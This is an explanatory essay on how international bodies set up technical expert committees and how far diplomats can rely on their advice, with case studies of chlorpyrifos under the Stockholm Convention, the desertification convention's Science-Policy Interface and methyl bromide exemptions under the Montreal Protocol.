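# Technical expert committees in international bodies and how far diplomats can rely on them

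## What a technical committee is and how an international body sets one up

A technical committee is a body that an international organisation or a treaty sets up to give expert advice to the governments that take the decisions. Those governments meet as a conference, a council or an assembly (the decision body), and many of the delegates are diplomats or ministry officials. They cannot check for themselves whether a pesticide builds up in fish or how much cod can be caught without depleting the stock, so they ask experts. Many large environmental treaties have such a committee. A note for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity covers the committees of six treaties, on biodiversity, climate, desertification, wildlife trade, migratory species and wetlands. The committees' names include "subsidiary body", "council" and "panel", but the name is a poor guide to who the members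 are.

### How a committee comes into being

A technical committee often begins with an article in a treaty. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly, accumulate in living things and travel far from where they were used. Article 19 provides for a committee to review further chemicals. The parties set up that committee at their first conference, in Uruguay in May 2005. Their two-sentence decision, *SC-1/7*, has a 36-paragraph annex containing the terms of reference, which define a committee's task, members, procedure and reporting line.

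Without a treaty, an international body can set up a technical committee by resolution. In 2018 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of experts on how states should behave in cyberspace, and that request was the group's only basis. Committees also differ in when they are created. The whaling nations founded their commission in 1948 and gave it a scientific committee in 1951. In the climate and ozone regimes, the scientific body was created with or before the political one, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of six environmental regimes.

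The Stockholm terms of reference are fairly typical. The committee has 31 members: eight from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, seven from Western Europe and similar states, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Central and Eastern Europe. Governments designate the members, who must be experts in assessing or managing chemicals, and the conference appoints them. They serve four-year terms, with at most two in a row. Each member signs a declaration of interests, and the conference, not the committee, rules on any conflict of interest. The committee may invite up to 30 outside experts. Its recommendations must include reasons and any dissenting views, so diplomats can see where the experts disagreed.

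### One question from request to decision

Farmers use the insecticide chlorpyrifos on rice, citrus and many other crops. In 2021 the European Union proposed that the convention ban it, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, a trade-press report on the Indian manufacturers who fought the proposal.

After a chemical is proposed, the treaty requires the committee to assess it in three stages. First, the committee checks whether the chemical meets the screening criteria, which are that it persists, accumulates, travels long distances and does harm. Second, it judges whether the harm far from the source is serious enough to call for global action, and gives its answer in a document called the risk profile. Third, it considers what controls would cost, what alternatives exist and, on that basis, whether the conference should ban the chemical, restrict it or allow exemptions.

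According to the *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, the committee agreed in January 2022 that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria. It put off adopting the risk profile in September 2022 because some members questioned how severe the effects were, then adopted it in October 2023. For the third stage, Caren Rauert of Germany was the drafter and Victorine Pinas of Suriname chaired the task group. Drafters start from existing peer-reviewed work, and technical papers must go out three months before a meeting. Review consists largely of comments, which the secretariat tables along with the responses.

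The committee discussed that third draft in Rome in September 2024, with 30 members and 110 observers attending. Rauert reported that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos and that alternatives existed for every use. Seven members wanted a ban with no exemptions. Xuezhi Xiao of China objected that the draft left out the exemptions countries had asked for and the cost of alternatives in developing countries, and several African members also wanted exemptions. After a smaller group worked on the text during the week, the committee recommended a ban with seven exemptions: five for pests in the field, one for ticks on cattle, and one for termites and borers in building foundations.

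At a conference in Geneva in spring 2025, governments decided to list the pesticide chlorpyrifos for elimination under the Stockholm Convention. In UNEP's *Draft decision* on the listing of chlorpyrifos (2025), the conference has "considered" the committee's documents and is "taking note" of its recommendation, wording that binds no one. Governments made new requests for exemptions on 2 May, including Russia for rapeseed and Costa Rica for pineapple, and the final list had 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network, which campaigned for a full ban, also counts 22 in *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) and complains that the committee's experts never reviewed the additions. The amendment enters into force on 9 October 2026, according to COLEAD's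 *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, about five years after the proposal to list the pesticide.

The governments followed the committee's advice on which chemicals to list. By September 2024, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, the conference had listed every chemical the committee had recommended, and in 2025 it listed three more. This count leaves out the exemptions, which are a large part of the decision for a farmer or a manufacturer.

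### Delegates, experts, staff and mixtures of them

A delegate committee is open to all member governments, and its members speak for their states. The biodiversity and desertification conventions each have one, and *The Role of the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice* calls the biodiversity body's role "inherently political". An expert panel is smaller, and its members serve in a personal capacity, as they do on the ozone treaty's technology panel. A technical secretariat is a permanent expert staff that carries out tasks such as inspection and may hold powers that governments have delegated to it.

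Staff have influence even where they have no such powers. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* treats the organisation's staff as go-betweens who help scientists reach a consensus, present it to the decision-makers, and manage the process by which they accept or reject it.

The Stockholm committee has the size and professional entry requirement of an expert panel, but governments pick its members, and the members disagree about their role. In the chlorpyrifos debate, Mohammed Khashashneh of Jordan reminded his colleagues that theirs was a scientific committee and that the conference could deal with social and economic concerns. Later that week Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone, who wanted an exemption for maize, said that he represented 52 countries and was still waiting to hear from his ministry. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon pressed for an exemption for cotton and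 had his reservations noted. The next spring the conference, the decision-making body Aoudou had advised, elected him to chair its following meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

The word "expert" in a group's title is an even less reliable guide to who its members are. The UN sets up "groups of governmental experts" on many security questions, including one on cyberspace that ran from 2019 to 2021. Its 25 members worked "in a personal capacity", according to *Group of Governmental Experts on advancing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*, a page from the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will. But the annex to the group's 2021 report, in which the UN published names and job titles, shows that members from 18 of the 25 countries held foreign-ministry or ambassadorial posts at the final sessions. Singapore sent the head of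 its cyber security agency and Mauritius the head of its computer emergency team, but they were in a small minority.

When a state's next official takes over a seat as a matter of course, the seat belongs to the state, whatever the rules call it. The same list also shows signs of this. Indonesia filled its seat with three different officials over four sessions, and Germany, Norway and Uruguay each changed theirs halfway through. For the group that reported in 2015, the United Nations list names three Belarusian diplomats for one seat.

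The cyberspace group worked on norms of state conduct and on how international law applies, and a diplomat may well be the expert on those matters. The group adopted its report by consensus, meaning that no member objected, so the report is good evidence of what 25 governments could accept in May 2021 but much weaker evidence on any technical point about computer networks.

### What the founders settle

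Whoever writes the terms of reference decides, deliberately or by omission, who appoints the members, who frames the question, who may edit the text, who pays, how fast the committee must answer, and what happens if the decision body cannot agree.

Disputes between states can disrupt appointments. In 2025 the countries of Central and Eastern Europe could not agree on nominations, and the conference lacked the quorum to settle it, so none of the fifteen seats it filled on the Stockholm committee went to an expert from that region. A similar dispute has held up the UN's new standing forum on cyber security. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, the European Union and many others want the chair to choose the officials who will lead the work, while Russia, China, Iran and a few more insist on consensus, which would give every state a veto over the names.

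The Stockholm rules protect the experts fairly well from governments that want to reframe the question or edit the text. Any party may propose a chemical, but the treaty sets the criteria, so a government that dislikes a proposal can dispute the evidence but cannot reword the question. The committee also adopts its own risk profile. When governments changed the committee's advice on chlorpyrifos, they did so in the decision, where anyone can compare their list of exemptions with the committee's.

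Funding is a weaker point. The convention pays travel and daily expenses so that members from developing countries and economies in transition can attend, but this does not provide them with data. When the chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, asked for a scientific basis for each exemption and cited China's papers as a model, John Mumbo of Kenya asked how members from countries without that capacity could supply anything similar.

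The committee should meet at least once a year, funds permitting, in time for its proposals to reach the next conference. It has no deadline for finishing its review of a chemical, and its review of short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, lasted ten years.

The sixth choice is the default rule, which determines whether nothing changes or the expert recommendation takes effect when governments cannot agree. Nothing changes under the Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty that makes exporters of listed chemicals obtain the importing country's informed consent. Its conference has agreed that chrysotile asbestos and the weedkiller paraquat meet every criterion for listing, but neither is listed because listing requires consensus and some parties object. In 2023 other parties proposed a new annex to get around the objections, but narrowly missed the three-fourths majority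 they needed. The parties also failed to reach consensus on chlorpyrifos. Days after agreeing to eliminate it under the Stockholm treaty, they "couldn't agree to share information about it during trade" under the Rotterdam one, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*.

The Stockholm treaty also requires a positive decision to list a chemical, but the new listing then binds most parties automatically unless they opt out within a set time. Under the Rotterdam rule, by contrast, a single objecting government can keep a chemical off the list for everyone.

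Andresen and colleagues conclude from the six regimes they studied that a committee's design matters but seldom decides the outcome, and that governments follow advice less as political conflict and scientific uncertainty grow. Design and conflict vary together in these few cases, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, the finding is a reason to check whether a successful committee had an easy problem before crediting its design.

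### What it means to rely on advice

Whether diplomats can rely on a technical committee depends on whether its advice is right, whether it arrives in time and in a form they can use, and whether other governments will accept it. Advice that fails any one of these tests can be useless in a negotiation.

The standard terms for judging technical advice are credibility, relevance and legitimacy. They come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a working paper whose argument reached more readers through the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Information is credible if a person sees it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a choice the person is facing at the time. It is legitimate if the person sees the process that produced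 it as unbiased and fair. The paper argues that advice works only if it clears a threshold on all three, with several audiences at once. For instance, the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions in which they had little interest. The climate panel's founders took great care over credibility, but in its early years participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were in it.

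All three terms describe perceptions, which matters most for credibility because advice can be credible and still be wrong. Cash and colleagues point out that diplomats who cannot check the science judge it indirectly, by who took part, whether interests seem to have steered the process, and whether the same organisation was right before. These are sensible things to look at, but they don't guarantee that the advice is right. Judging that requires separate evidence, above all a record of past advice that somebody has compared with what happened.

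Their evidence comes from water management, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and fisheries, not arms control or security, and they admit they found no formula for balancing the three. Sometimes one measure helps with all of them, such as bringing in scientists from countries an assessment had left out. Often, though, strengthening one weakens another. Crop scientists in conventional breeding programmes were wary of involving farmers because it would have made field trials harder to standardise. They kept their credibility but bred varieties that lacked the taste and storage life farmers wanted. Canada's fisheries department worked closely with its scientific advisers, which tends to make advice more relevant to managers, but by the late 1980s inshore fishermen regarded those advisers as politicised.

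The Stockholm committee made a similar trade over chlorpyrifos, this time in favour of legitimacy. To meet the objections of members who wanted more exemptions, Dawson added a sentence saying that some countries might need more time to phase out certain uses. Aoudou remarked that the wording was very broad and that the reasons for the existing exemptions would apply to other crops as well. The committee adopted the decision. The new sentence named no crop or country, so it gave the conference almost no guidance, and the governments chose the crops themselves in Geneva.

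## When the committee is made up of government delegates: the desertification and biodiversity conventions

The UN Convention to Combat Desertification (UNCCD), which governments agreed in 1994, deals mainly with land in dry regions that is losing its capacity to support crops, animals and people. It set up a Committee on Science and Technology to advise the conference of the parties, and requires the committee to consist of government representatives. The Convention on Biological Diversity, agreed in 1992, has the same requirement for its scientific body. Members of these committees know what their governments will accept, but much of the science has to come from outside the committees.

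### Borrowed science

Science had a weak position in the desertification treaty from the start. The UN gave the negotiators a scientific advisory panel, but campaign groups had more influence on the text, as Akhtar-Schuster, Amiraslani and colleagues recount in *Designing a new science-policy communication mechanism for the UN Convention* (2016). After the treaty entered into force in 1996, its committee of government delegates drew first on ad hoc panels of scientists and then, from 2001 to 2007, on a Group of Experts. In 2007 the parties asked the committee to run its future sessions largely as scientific conferences, the first of which took place in 2009.

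None of these arrangements had much immediate effect. Grainger, a geographer at the University of Leeds, suggested several reasons in 2009, and the 2016 paper he co-wrote repeats them. The parties picked advisers mainly to represent the convention's five regions and put competence second. The advisers answered only to the convention, so their work got no peer review or other outside quality check. Money was short, and communication within the convention was poor.

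The convention also relied on a fairly small number of scientists who mostly accepted its official definition of desertification. Many others who study damaged land define the word differently or reject it altogether. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the parties had attended to legitimacy but neglected credibility.

In 2009 the conference asked the committee to find something better. The committee considered four options: using existing scientific networks, creating a new network, relying on an existing intergovernmental body such as the climate panel, or founding a new panel on land and soil. The delegates could not agree on any of them, so in 2011 the conference gave the problem to a working group of twelve scientists.

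All twelve helped write the 2016 paper, so it is the designers' account of their own remedy. Its history of the failures is probably sound, since the parties themselves kept replacing one arrangement with another, but its case for the remedy needs support from other sources.

The working group started from a theory that scientists and officials communicate best in a small joint group where each side answers to its own colleagues. The officials answer to governments, and the scientists answer to other scientists through peer review. The group then asked whether an existing panel could supply the knowledge. From samples of published papers it worked out that the convention needed 23 disciplines, with agronomy, geography and soil science among the most important. Papers on biodiversity came mostly from biologists, ecologists, zoologists and plant scientists, and about a third of the climate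 panel's knowledge came from atmospheric science. The group concluded that neither the climate panel nor the new biodiversity platform, IPBES, could provide everything the convention needed. (IPBES is an intergovernmental body, separate from the biodiversity convention, that assesses the state of nature.)

The working group's method was rough. The climate panel had not published most of its authors' departments, so the group assigned 33 chapters to disciplines itself. Counting who has written about a subject is also an indirect way to identify who should advise on it. Both bodies later published large reports on land, IPBES in 2018 and the climate panel in 2019, so the subject was closer to their work than the exercise had suggested.

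The working group proposed three new bodies. A Science-Policy Interface would bring scientists and delegates together, an independent group of scientists would write peer-reviewed assessments, and regional hubs would collect local knowledge. In September 2013 the conference created the Interface and paid for it from the core budget. The conference could only encourage the other two, because scientists would have to found an independent group themselves. The designers expected this to be difficult, because scientists were happy to serve on UN panels but much less willing to organise themselves internationally, and the founders would bear a financial risk before they won any contracts.

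The parties set up the Interface, which they would control, but not the independent group that would have answered to the scientific community. Five of the Interface's first twenty members came from the committee's Bureau, the small group of delegates who run the committee's business between sessions. The regions nominated five more, and the Bureau selected the other ten after an open call. Three observers also attended.

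### What the Interface changed

The Interface is clearly better than what came before it on competence and peer review. In 2025, 106 people from 49 countries answered its call for scientists, according to UNCCD's *Preparations for the future functioning of the Science-Policy Interface* (2026). The Bureau ranked them, mainly on scientific impact and experience of working with policymakers. It chose nine: one from the Western group and two each from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Eastern Europe. The Bureau still balances regions, but it now chooses from a large field of candidates. Independent scientists also review the Interface's technical reports before publication.

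Funding and communication are still problems. The Interface dropped two of the in-person meetings it had planned for 2025 and 2026 because it lacked money. An external assessment found that the Interface had raised the convention's credibility but still struggled to get its work used. UNCCD's *Ways of ensuring adequate technical support for the Science-Policy Interface* (2026) summarises complaints that the Interface has patchy contact with the officials who handle the convention in each country, tailors its reports poorly to what parties need, and coordinates unevenly with other scientific bodies.

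Akhtar-Schuster, Stringer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Science in the Implementation*, traced the Interface's work through committee papers into the decisions of three conferences. That work contributed to about a quarter of the decisions in 2015 (9 of 35) and 2017 (9 of 36), and to nearly two-fifths in 2019 (13 of 33). The early figures may be too low, because some of the first contributions were hard to trace.

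A "contribution" could be anything from a framework that the parties endorsed to background for a working paper. The figures don't show how many of the Interface's recommendations governments accepted or whether any land recovered as a result.

The people who did the counting had a stake in the result. Two of the six authors, Mariam Akhtar-Schuster and Lindsay Stringer, had helped to design the Interface, and three others had co-written one of its reports. Akhtar-Schuster and Stringer also carried out the external assessment, *Second review of the UNCCD Science-Policy Interface*. The review's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise because they went against the assessors' interest.

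The best evidence for the Interface concerns land degradation neutrality. A country that adopts this goal aims to offset any new damage to land by restoring land elsewhere, so that the total stock of healthy land does not shrink. In 2015 the governments at the conference asked for guidance on setting national targets. The Interface's scientists wrote a framework, which the conference formally endorsed in 2017. By the time of the 2022 study, 98 national reports on target-setting were available. The framework deserves only part of the credit for them, because the convention's funding arm helped countries produce the reports and the UN's development goals already included a neutrality target.

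### Ulaanbaatar, August 2026

In December 2024 the parties made the Interface permanent. At their next conference, in Ulaanbaatar in August 2026, they had to decide how it would work in future and what to do with its latest findings. On the committee's opening day, Russia blocked discussion of the findings.

As Benoni, Calabretta and colleagues report in *Summary of the Seventeenth Session of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), Russia opposed a Ukrainian expert's participation in the Interface. It offered to lift its objection if a Russian expert could join a working group on the convention's future strategy. Ukraine replied that the Bureau chooses the Interface's independent scientists on merit through an open call, and that the countries of the region were still discussing the Russian nomination to the working group.

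The findings stayed off the agenda for ten days. On the morning of 28 August, the last day, Russia withdrew its objection. It cited progress on the working group and, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, repeated its concern that it was unrepresented in the convention's bodies. The committee sent the findings to its contact group, the smaller meeting where delegates negotiate text. The group finished shortly after 6 p.m., according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 28 August 2026* (2026).

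Weeks earlier, the secretariat had prepared a draft decision on the findings, which took up about two pages of UNCCD's *Draft decisions for consideration at the seventeenth session* (2026). The delegates agreed that they had no time to go through it and instead wrote a single new paragraph, which appears in the chair's draft, UNCCD's *Activities of the Science-Policy Interface* (2026). In it the conference "Invites Parties that wish to do so to consider, as appropriate" the information and conclusions in the Interface's report, in line with their national circumstances, priorities and needs. The conference adopted that wording, which does not require governments even to read the report.

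The paragraph was weak because time had run out, so it isn't evidence that governments doubted the science. But a delegate committee can lose the chance to act on two years of work because of an unrelated dispute, as happened here. An expert panel could have published the same findings without anyone's approval, but it would still have needed the same conference to act on them.

The committee postponed its decision on a guide to planning for drought and increasing dryness until the next conference. An institute of the United Nations University had written the guide, and Mongolia, Algeria, Switzerland, Mexico and the European Union all praised it. In the contact group, one party wanted to delete references to the climate and biodiversity conventions and to the UN framework on disaster risk. The talks then stalled, partly over agenda items that Russia and the United States had blocked elsewhere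 in the conference.

Delegates also argued at length about who should control the Interface. The secretariat had proposed that the conference merely acknowledge the working procedures the Bureau had written and let the Bureau refine them. It also proposed an open call, within six months, for an institution to host a technical support unit. Brazil wanted the parties to choose the topics of major reports and approve any change in procedure. In the final decision, the conference adopted only "initial" procedures and ruled that no support unit could start work until the conference had approved its terms of reference.

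Some parties went further and wanted governments to approve everything the Interface produces. Others objected that this would make the Interface too slow to be useful. The full committee meets about every two years, whereas the Bureau's procedures allow for advice within days or weeks. As a compromise, the committee will approve the summaries of the largest reports, as the climate panel's member governments approve the summaries of its reports. The secretariat will estimate the time and money needed to negotiate such a summary. Shorter assessments and urgent advice will not need approval.

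### The biodiversity convention's scientific body

Article 25 of the Convention on Biological Diversity sets up the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice, known as SBSTTA. The government representatives who sit on it must be competent in the relevant field.

SBSTTA gives its advice as recommendations, which often contain a draft decision for the conference to adopt. A phrase that gets through SBSTTA is harder to remove at the conference, so governments have good reason to fight over the wording early and to send people who can negotiate. When the delegates can't agree, they put the disputed words in square brackets and pass the text on, so the advice the conference receives from its scientific body is partly a record of where governments disagree.

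The desertification convention works in much the same way. Its secretariat described the draft decisions it sent to the science committee in 2026 as a starting point for "discussion and further negotiation".

Koetz and colleagues argue in a 2008 study that SBSTTA's political role is built into the body. If they are right, putting more scientists on national delegations would help only a little, because each scientist would still be speaking for a state and might have instructions to bracket a sentence they know is correct.

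In October 2025 the parties disagreed at SBSTTA over whether to "welcome" or "take note of" two assessments by IPBES. One covers the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. The other covers the underlying causes of biodiversity loss and the "transformative change" in economies and societies that could reverse it. Welcoming a report expresses approval, while taking note of it only acknowledges receipt. The choice of verb does not change the findings, but other governments can quote a report that everyone has welcomed in later negotiations, so a government that dislikes the policies the report supports will prefer the weaker verb.

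The member states of IPBES negotiate and approve the summary of each assessment before it is published. Many of the governments at SBSTTA had therefore already had a say in the summaries, but they still argued a second time.

As of early October 2026, the parties have not settled the wording. They can do so at the conference in Yerevan from 19 to 30 October. The desertification convention has already dealt with the same two assessments through the Interface, which summarised their main messages in the report that parties may now consider if they wish.

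### The case for letting delegates argue

Defenders of delegate committees argue that governments are readier to act on findings they have debated themselves, and that poorer states gain a voice in advice that richer countries' scientists would otherwise dominate. Benoni and colleagues report that some delegates in Ulaanbaatar made a similar case for government approval of the Interface's reports, which they expected to make the reports more visible, add to their political weight and improve the balance between regions.

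The record offers limited support for the claim that involving governments makes them act on the findings. Land degradation neutrality is the best example, because governments asked for the framework, endorsed it and then reported on their targets. But scientists wrote the framework and other scientists reviewed it, without the delegates taking part. This supports giving governments a say in choosing the question and adopting the answer, but it provides no evidence that negotiating the findings themselves makes governments act on them.

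The IPBES dispute counts against the claim, because approval by governments in one body did not stop governments from reopening the matter in another. But it is only one dispute, and it could still end with the parties welcoming both assessments in Yerevan. Neither convention provides a clean test, which would compare findings that delegates had negotiated with similar findings that they had not.

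The evidence for the claim about voice is stronger. Niger told the desertification committee that the drought guide should put more emphasis on the effects on Africa, a substantive point that a small panel of specialists might have missed. Zimbabwe asked for more African scientists on the Interface, and Argentina asked for regional branches so that scientists from every region could take part. Six of the nine scientists the Bureau chose in 2025 came from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. A panel recruited only through established scientific networks would probably have had a different regional mix.

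However, speaking in the negotiations achieves little when a single objection can block a decision. Zimbabwe, Senegal and others had asked for money and technology to go with the drought guide, but they did not get even a decision on the guide itself. At one point a regional group was so frustrated that it suspended negotiations on every decision for a few hours. Consensus gives Niger the same veto as Russia or the United States, but a veto does not help a country that needs a decision to be adopted.

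Poorer states may do better with the Interface's urgent advice, which delegates do not have to negotiate. Under the Bureau's procedures, a party can raise a request at any time through its regional group, one of the convention's bureaus or the secretariat. The Interface should reply within a month on whether it can take on the work. It tried this out before the Ulaanbaatar conference, at the request of the secretariat and the convention's funding arm, with a short assessment of how to control sand and dust storms at their source.

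## The ozone treaty's technology panel: advice that governments used

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel tells these governments which substitutes work and what they cost. Its experts do not negotiate, unlike the delegates on the desertification and biodiversity committees. Some of them work for companies that make or use the chemicals.

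### Members and mandate

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for new delegates, lists three of these panels. One covers atmospheric science, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the technology panel, was formed in 1990, when two earlier panels on technical and economic questions merged.

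The panel's current terms of reference are in the annex to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012. The panel has about 18 to 22 members, including the two co-chairs of each technical options committee. Each committee has about 20 specialists who assess the alternatives in one field. The five current committees cover foams, fire suppression, the pesticide methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning.

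Governments nominate the panel's members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its other members after consulting the panel and the experts' governments. About half the seats should go to people from developing countries. Nobody who represents a party may serve, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

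Observers may not attend the panel's meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts. The members agree their reports by consensus and must record minority views. When a committee finishes a report, the panel can add comments but cannot change the text, apart from editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. Governments therefore cannot mark a finding as disputed before they receive the report.

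The terms of reference also forbid the panel to evaluate or recommend policy, or to judge how well national plans have worked. The panel can report whether a new refrigerant works in supermarket freezers and what the conversion costs, but the parties decide whether and when to ban the old one. The panel may make technical recommendations if the parties specifically ask for them.

### From a question to a binding limit

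A question usually takes about a year to answer. The parties put it to the panel in a decision at their annual meeting. The panel passes it to one of the committees or sets up a temporary task force, which can include outside experts. The panel normally finishes the report by the following May or June. A working group open to all parties discusses the report in June or July and may ask for more analysis. At the end of the year the parties meet again and decide.

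Parties that want tighter limits on a chemical the treaty already controls can use a procedure called adjustment. UNEP's *Article 2* sets out the 1987 wording. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only if those efforts fail. The proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, a threshold also found in the later treaty text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry. In the 1987 version, the parties in favour also had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest users from being outvoted by many small ones.

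An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, whereas a government can opt out of a new listing under the Stockholm Convention. Adjustments normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify them. They can only cover chemicals already on the ozone treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

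Methyl bromide went through both procedures. It is a toxic gas that farmers use to clear soil of insects, weeds and diseases before planting, and millers use against pests in buildings. The parties added it by amendment in 1992 and froze industrialised countries' production and consumption at the 1991 level. In 1995 they agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2010, and in 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004). The parties can adjust the treaty's scientific values in the same way. In 1995 they lowered methyl bromide's official ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage each kilogram does, from 0.7 to 0.6 (University of Oregon, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

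Governments still have to put an adjustment into national law. The United States had planned to end production in 2001, earlier than the treaty required. In 1998 Congress barred the government from ending production before 2005, to match the treaty's new schedule. The international decision to speed up the phase-out therefore gave American growers four more years.

### Why companies shared what they knew

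Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), attributes much of the panel's success to its narrow questions. Companies knew far more than governments about which substitutes worked, but they could have kept that knowledge to themselves or exaggerated the difficulties. A broad question, such as whether the world should ban a chemical, would have invited lobbying. But an engineer can test whether a water-based cleaner can replace a solvent on circuit boards, and other engineers can check the answer.

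Companies also had reasons to answer the panel's questions. Once governments had set a phase-out date, a manufacturer that relied on a solvent being phased out had to find a replacement, and its engineer on a committee could learn what other firms had tried. A chemical company selling a substitute benefited if the panel reported that the substitute worked. If an expert falsely claimed that nothing worked, a competitor or supplier on the same committee could contradict them.

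Some current members have professional ties to both the controlled chemicals and their replacements. In his declaration in UNEP's *TEAP Members*, Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the medical and chemicals committee, states that he is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that pays for his work on the panel. AGC makes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants and propellants that the parties agreed in 2016 to phase down because they warm the climate. It also makes hydrofluoroolefins, newer chemicals that can replace many HFCs. Adam Chattaway, who co-chairs the fire suppression committee, is a chief engineer at Collins Aerospace, which makes fire-suppression systems for aircraft. He has researched the ozone-depleting gases in such systems, and their replacements, for more than 35 years, experience that would be hard to find outside the industry.

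*Importance of the Teap in Technology Cooperation* (Rand and Singh, 1998) gives partly different reasons for the panel's success: the quality of its experts, the professional benefit they got from the work, their technical and geographical diversity, and support from many organisations. The ozone treaty never had a second technology panel without industry members, so there is no direct way to tell which of these factors mattered most. Parson's explanation can be tested, however. If companies told the truth because they expected a ban, their answers should become less reliable once they can hope for an exemption.

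### Methyl bromide: the exemptions for 2005

When the parties set the 2005 deadline, they also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. A government could nominate a use if the loss of methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government itself judged the market disruption, and the panel could not review that judgment. The panel's methyl bromide committee reviewed the rest, including whether users had done everything feasible to reduce their use, whether existing stocks would be enough, and whether anyone was making a proper effort to develop alternatives.

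Governments nominated 15,838 tonnes in the first round for 2005, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004). In October 2003 the committee put 47 nominations, for 10,514 tonnes or about two-thirds of the total, in a category called "noted". In these cases it could not determine why an alternative would fail but accepted the nominating government's statement that it would.

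The parties told the panel to drop the category and judge each nomination. It then recommended 44 of the 47, in full or in part, for a total of 8,511 tonnes. Across all the nominations in the round, it recommended 13,158 tonnes, 17% less than governments had asked for.

Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, told the parties that the committee needed more guidance, in particular on what counted as "economically feasible" and how much effort to develop alternatives was "appropriate". These questions were much broader than whether a substitute worked. Part of the difficulty was legal. The committee had recommended many exemptions because national or local rules prohibited alternatives that were otherwise available.

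The United States made by far the largest request. It sought 9,446 tonnes for 2005 in a draft decision that it put to the special meeting in Montreal in March 2004, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex III*. The uses that the parties approved, listed in UNEP's *Annex II*, total 8,942 tonnes, including 2,865 for tomatoes, 1,834 for strawberries and less than one for smokehouse ham. UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/3* describes the listed quantities as the ones the panel recommended. The parties therefore adopted the panel's figure for the United States, which was about 500 tonnes below the American proposal.

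The parties also followed the panel's advice on how long the exemptions should last. The United States wanted approval for 2005, 2006 and 2007 together. The panel had warned that exemptions longer than a year might discourage growers from adopting alternatives. The parties approved exemptions for 2005 only and left the longer proposal for a later meeting.

The United States, however, got exactly the 7,659 tonnes of new production in its draft. American users were to take the remaining 1,283 tonnes from stocks. An environmental campaigner at the meeting cited data suggesting that American stocks exceeded 40% of US baseline consumption, while the whole exemption was about 35%. If that figure was right, the stocks could have covered all the approved uses for the year. The parties' criteria allowed new production only where stocks were insufficient.

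The United States soon recovered most of the difference. Down To Earth (2004) reported that in November 2004 the parties granted industrialised countries more than 2,600 additional tonnes for 2005. The American total rose to about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of the 1991 level, according to Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). The network, which campaigned against the exemptions, pointed out that American consumption would go up in the year it was supposed to end.

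European figures suggest that the committee's recommendations were too generous, at least for some countries. In March 2004 the parties approved about 4,010 tonnes for seven countries in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* on that year's exemptions allowed only 2,777 tonnes, about 30% less, because alternatives had spread since governments drew up their requests. Some requests may also have been too high from the start. The committee had not found this saving with the information governments gave it.

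### Disputes over conduct, and new rules

The committee's independence came into question during the March 2004 meeting. A representative of California's strawberry growers said the recommended amount was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Banks agreed on the spot that the committee should revisit its figure and accepted the growers' number. The European Community's delegate objected that the panel had a set procedure and should not change its figures whenever someone asked. Growers in other countries might also have wanted increases, but not all of their governments were present.

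Banks then said that he had repeated the number without meaning to endorse it, and that the committee could not amend its recommendations in the middle of a meeting. The parties sent the request to the committee's next session, which began two days after the meeting closed. But the parties themselves granted Spain the extra amount it wanted for strawberries, after its delegate said that the committee had already received the supporting information.

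Several governments wanted to reorganise the committee, which then had 35 members. The parties adopted a decision on reviewing its procedures and terms of reference, and in November 2004 they adopted two more, one on the review and one on financial help for the committee, according to the list of decisions in UNEP's *Sixteenth Meeting of the Parties*.

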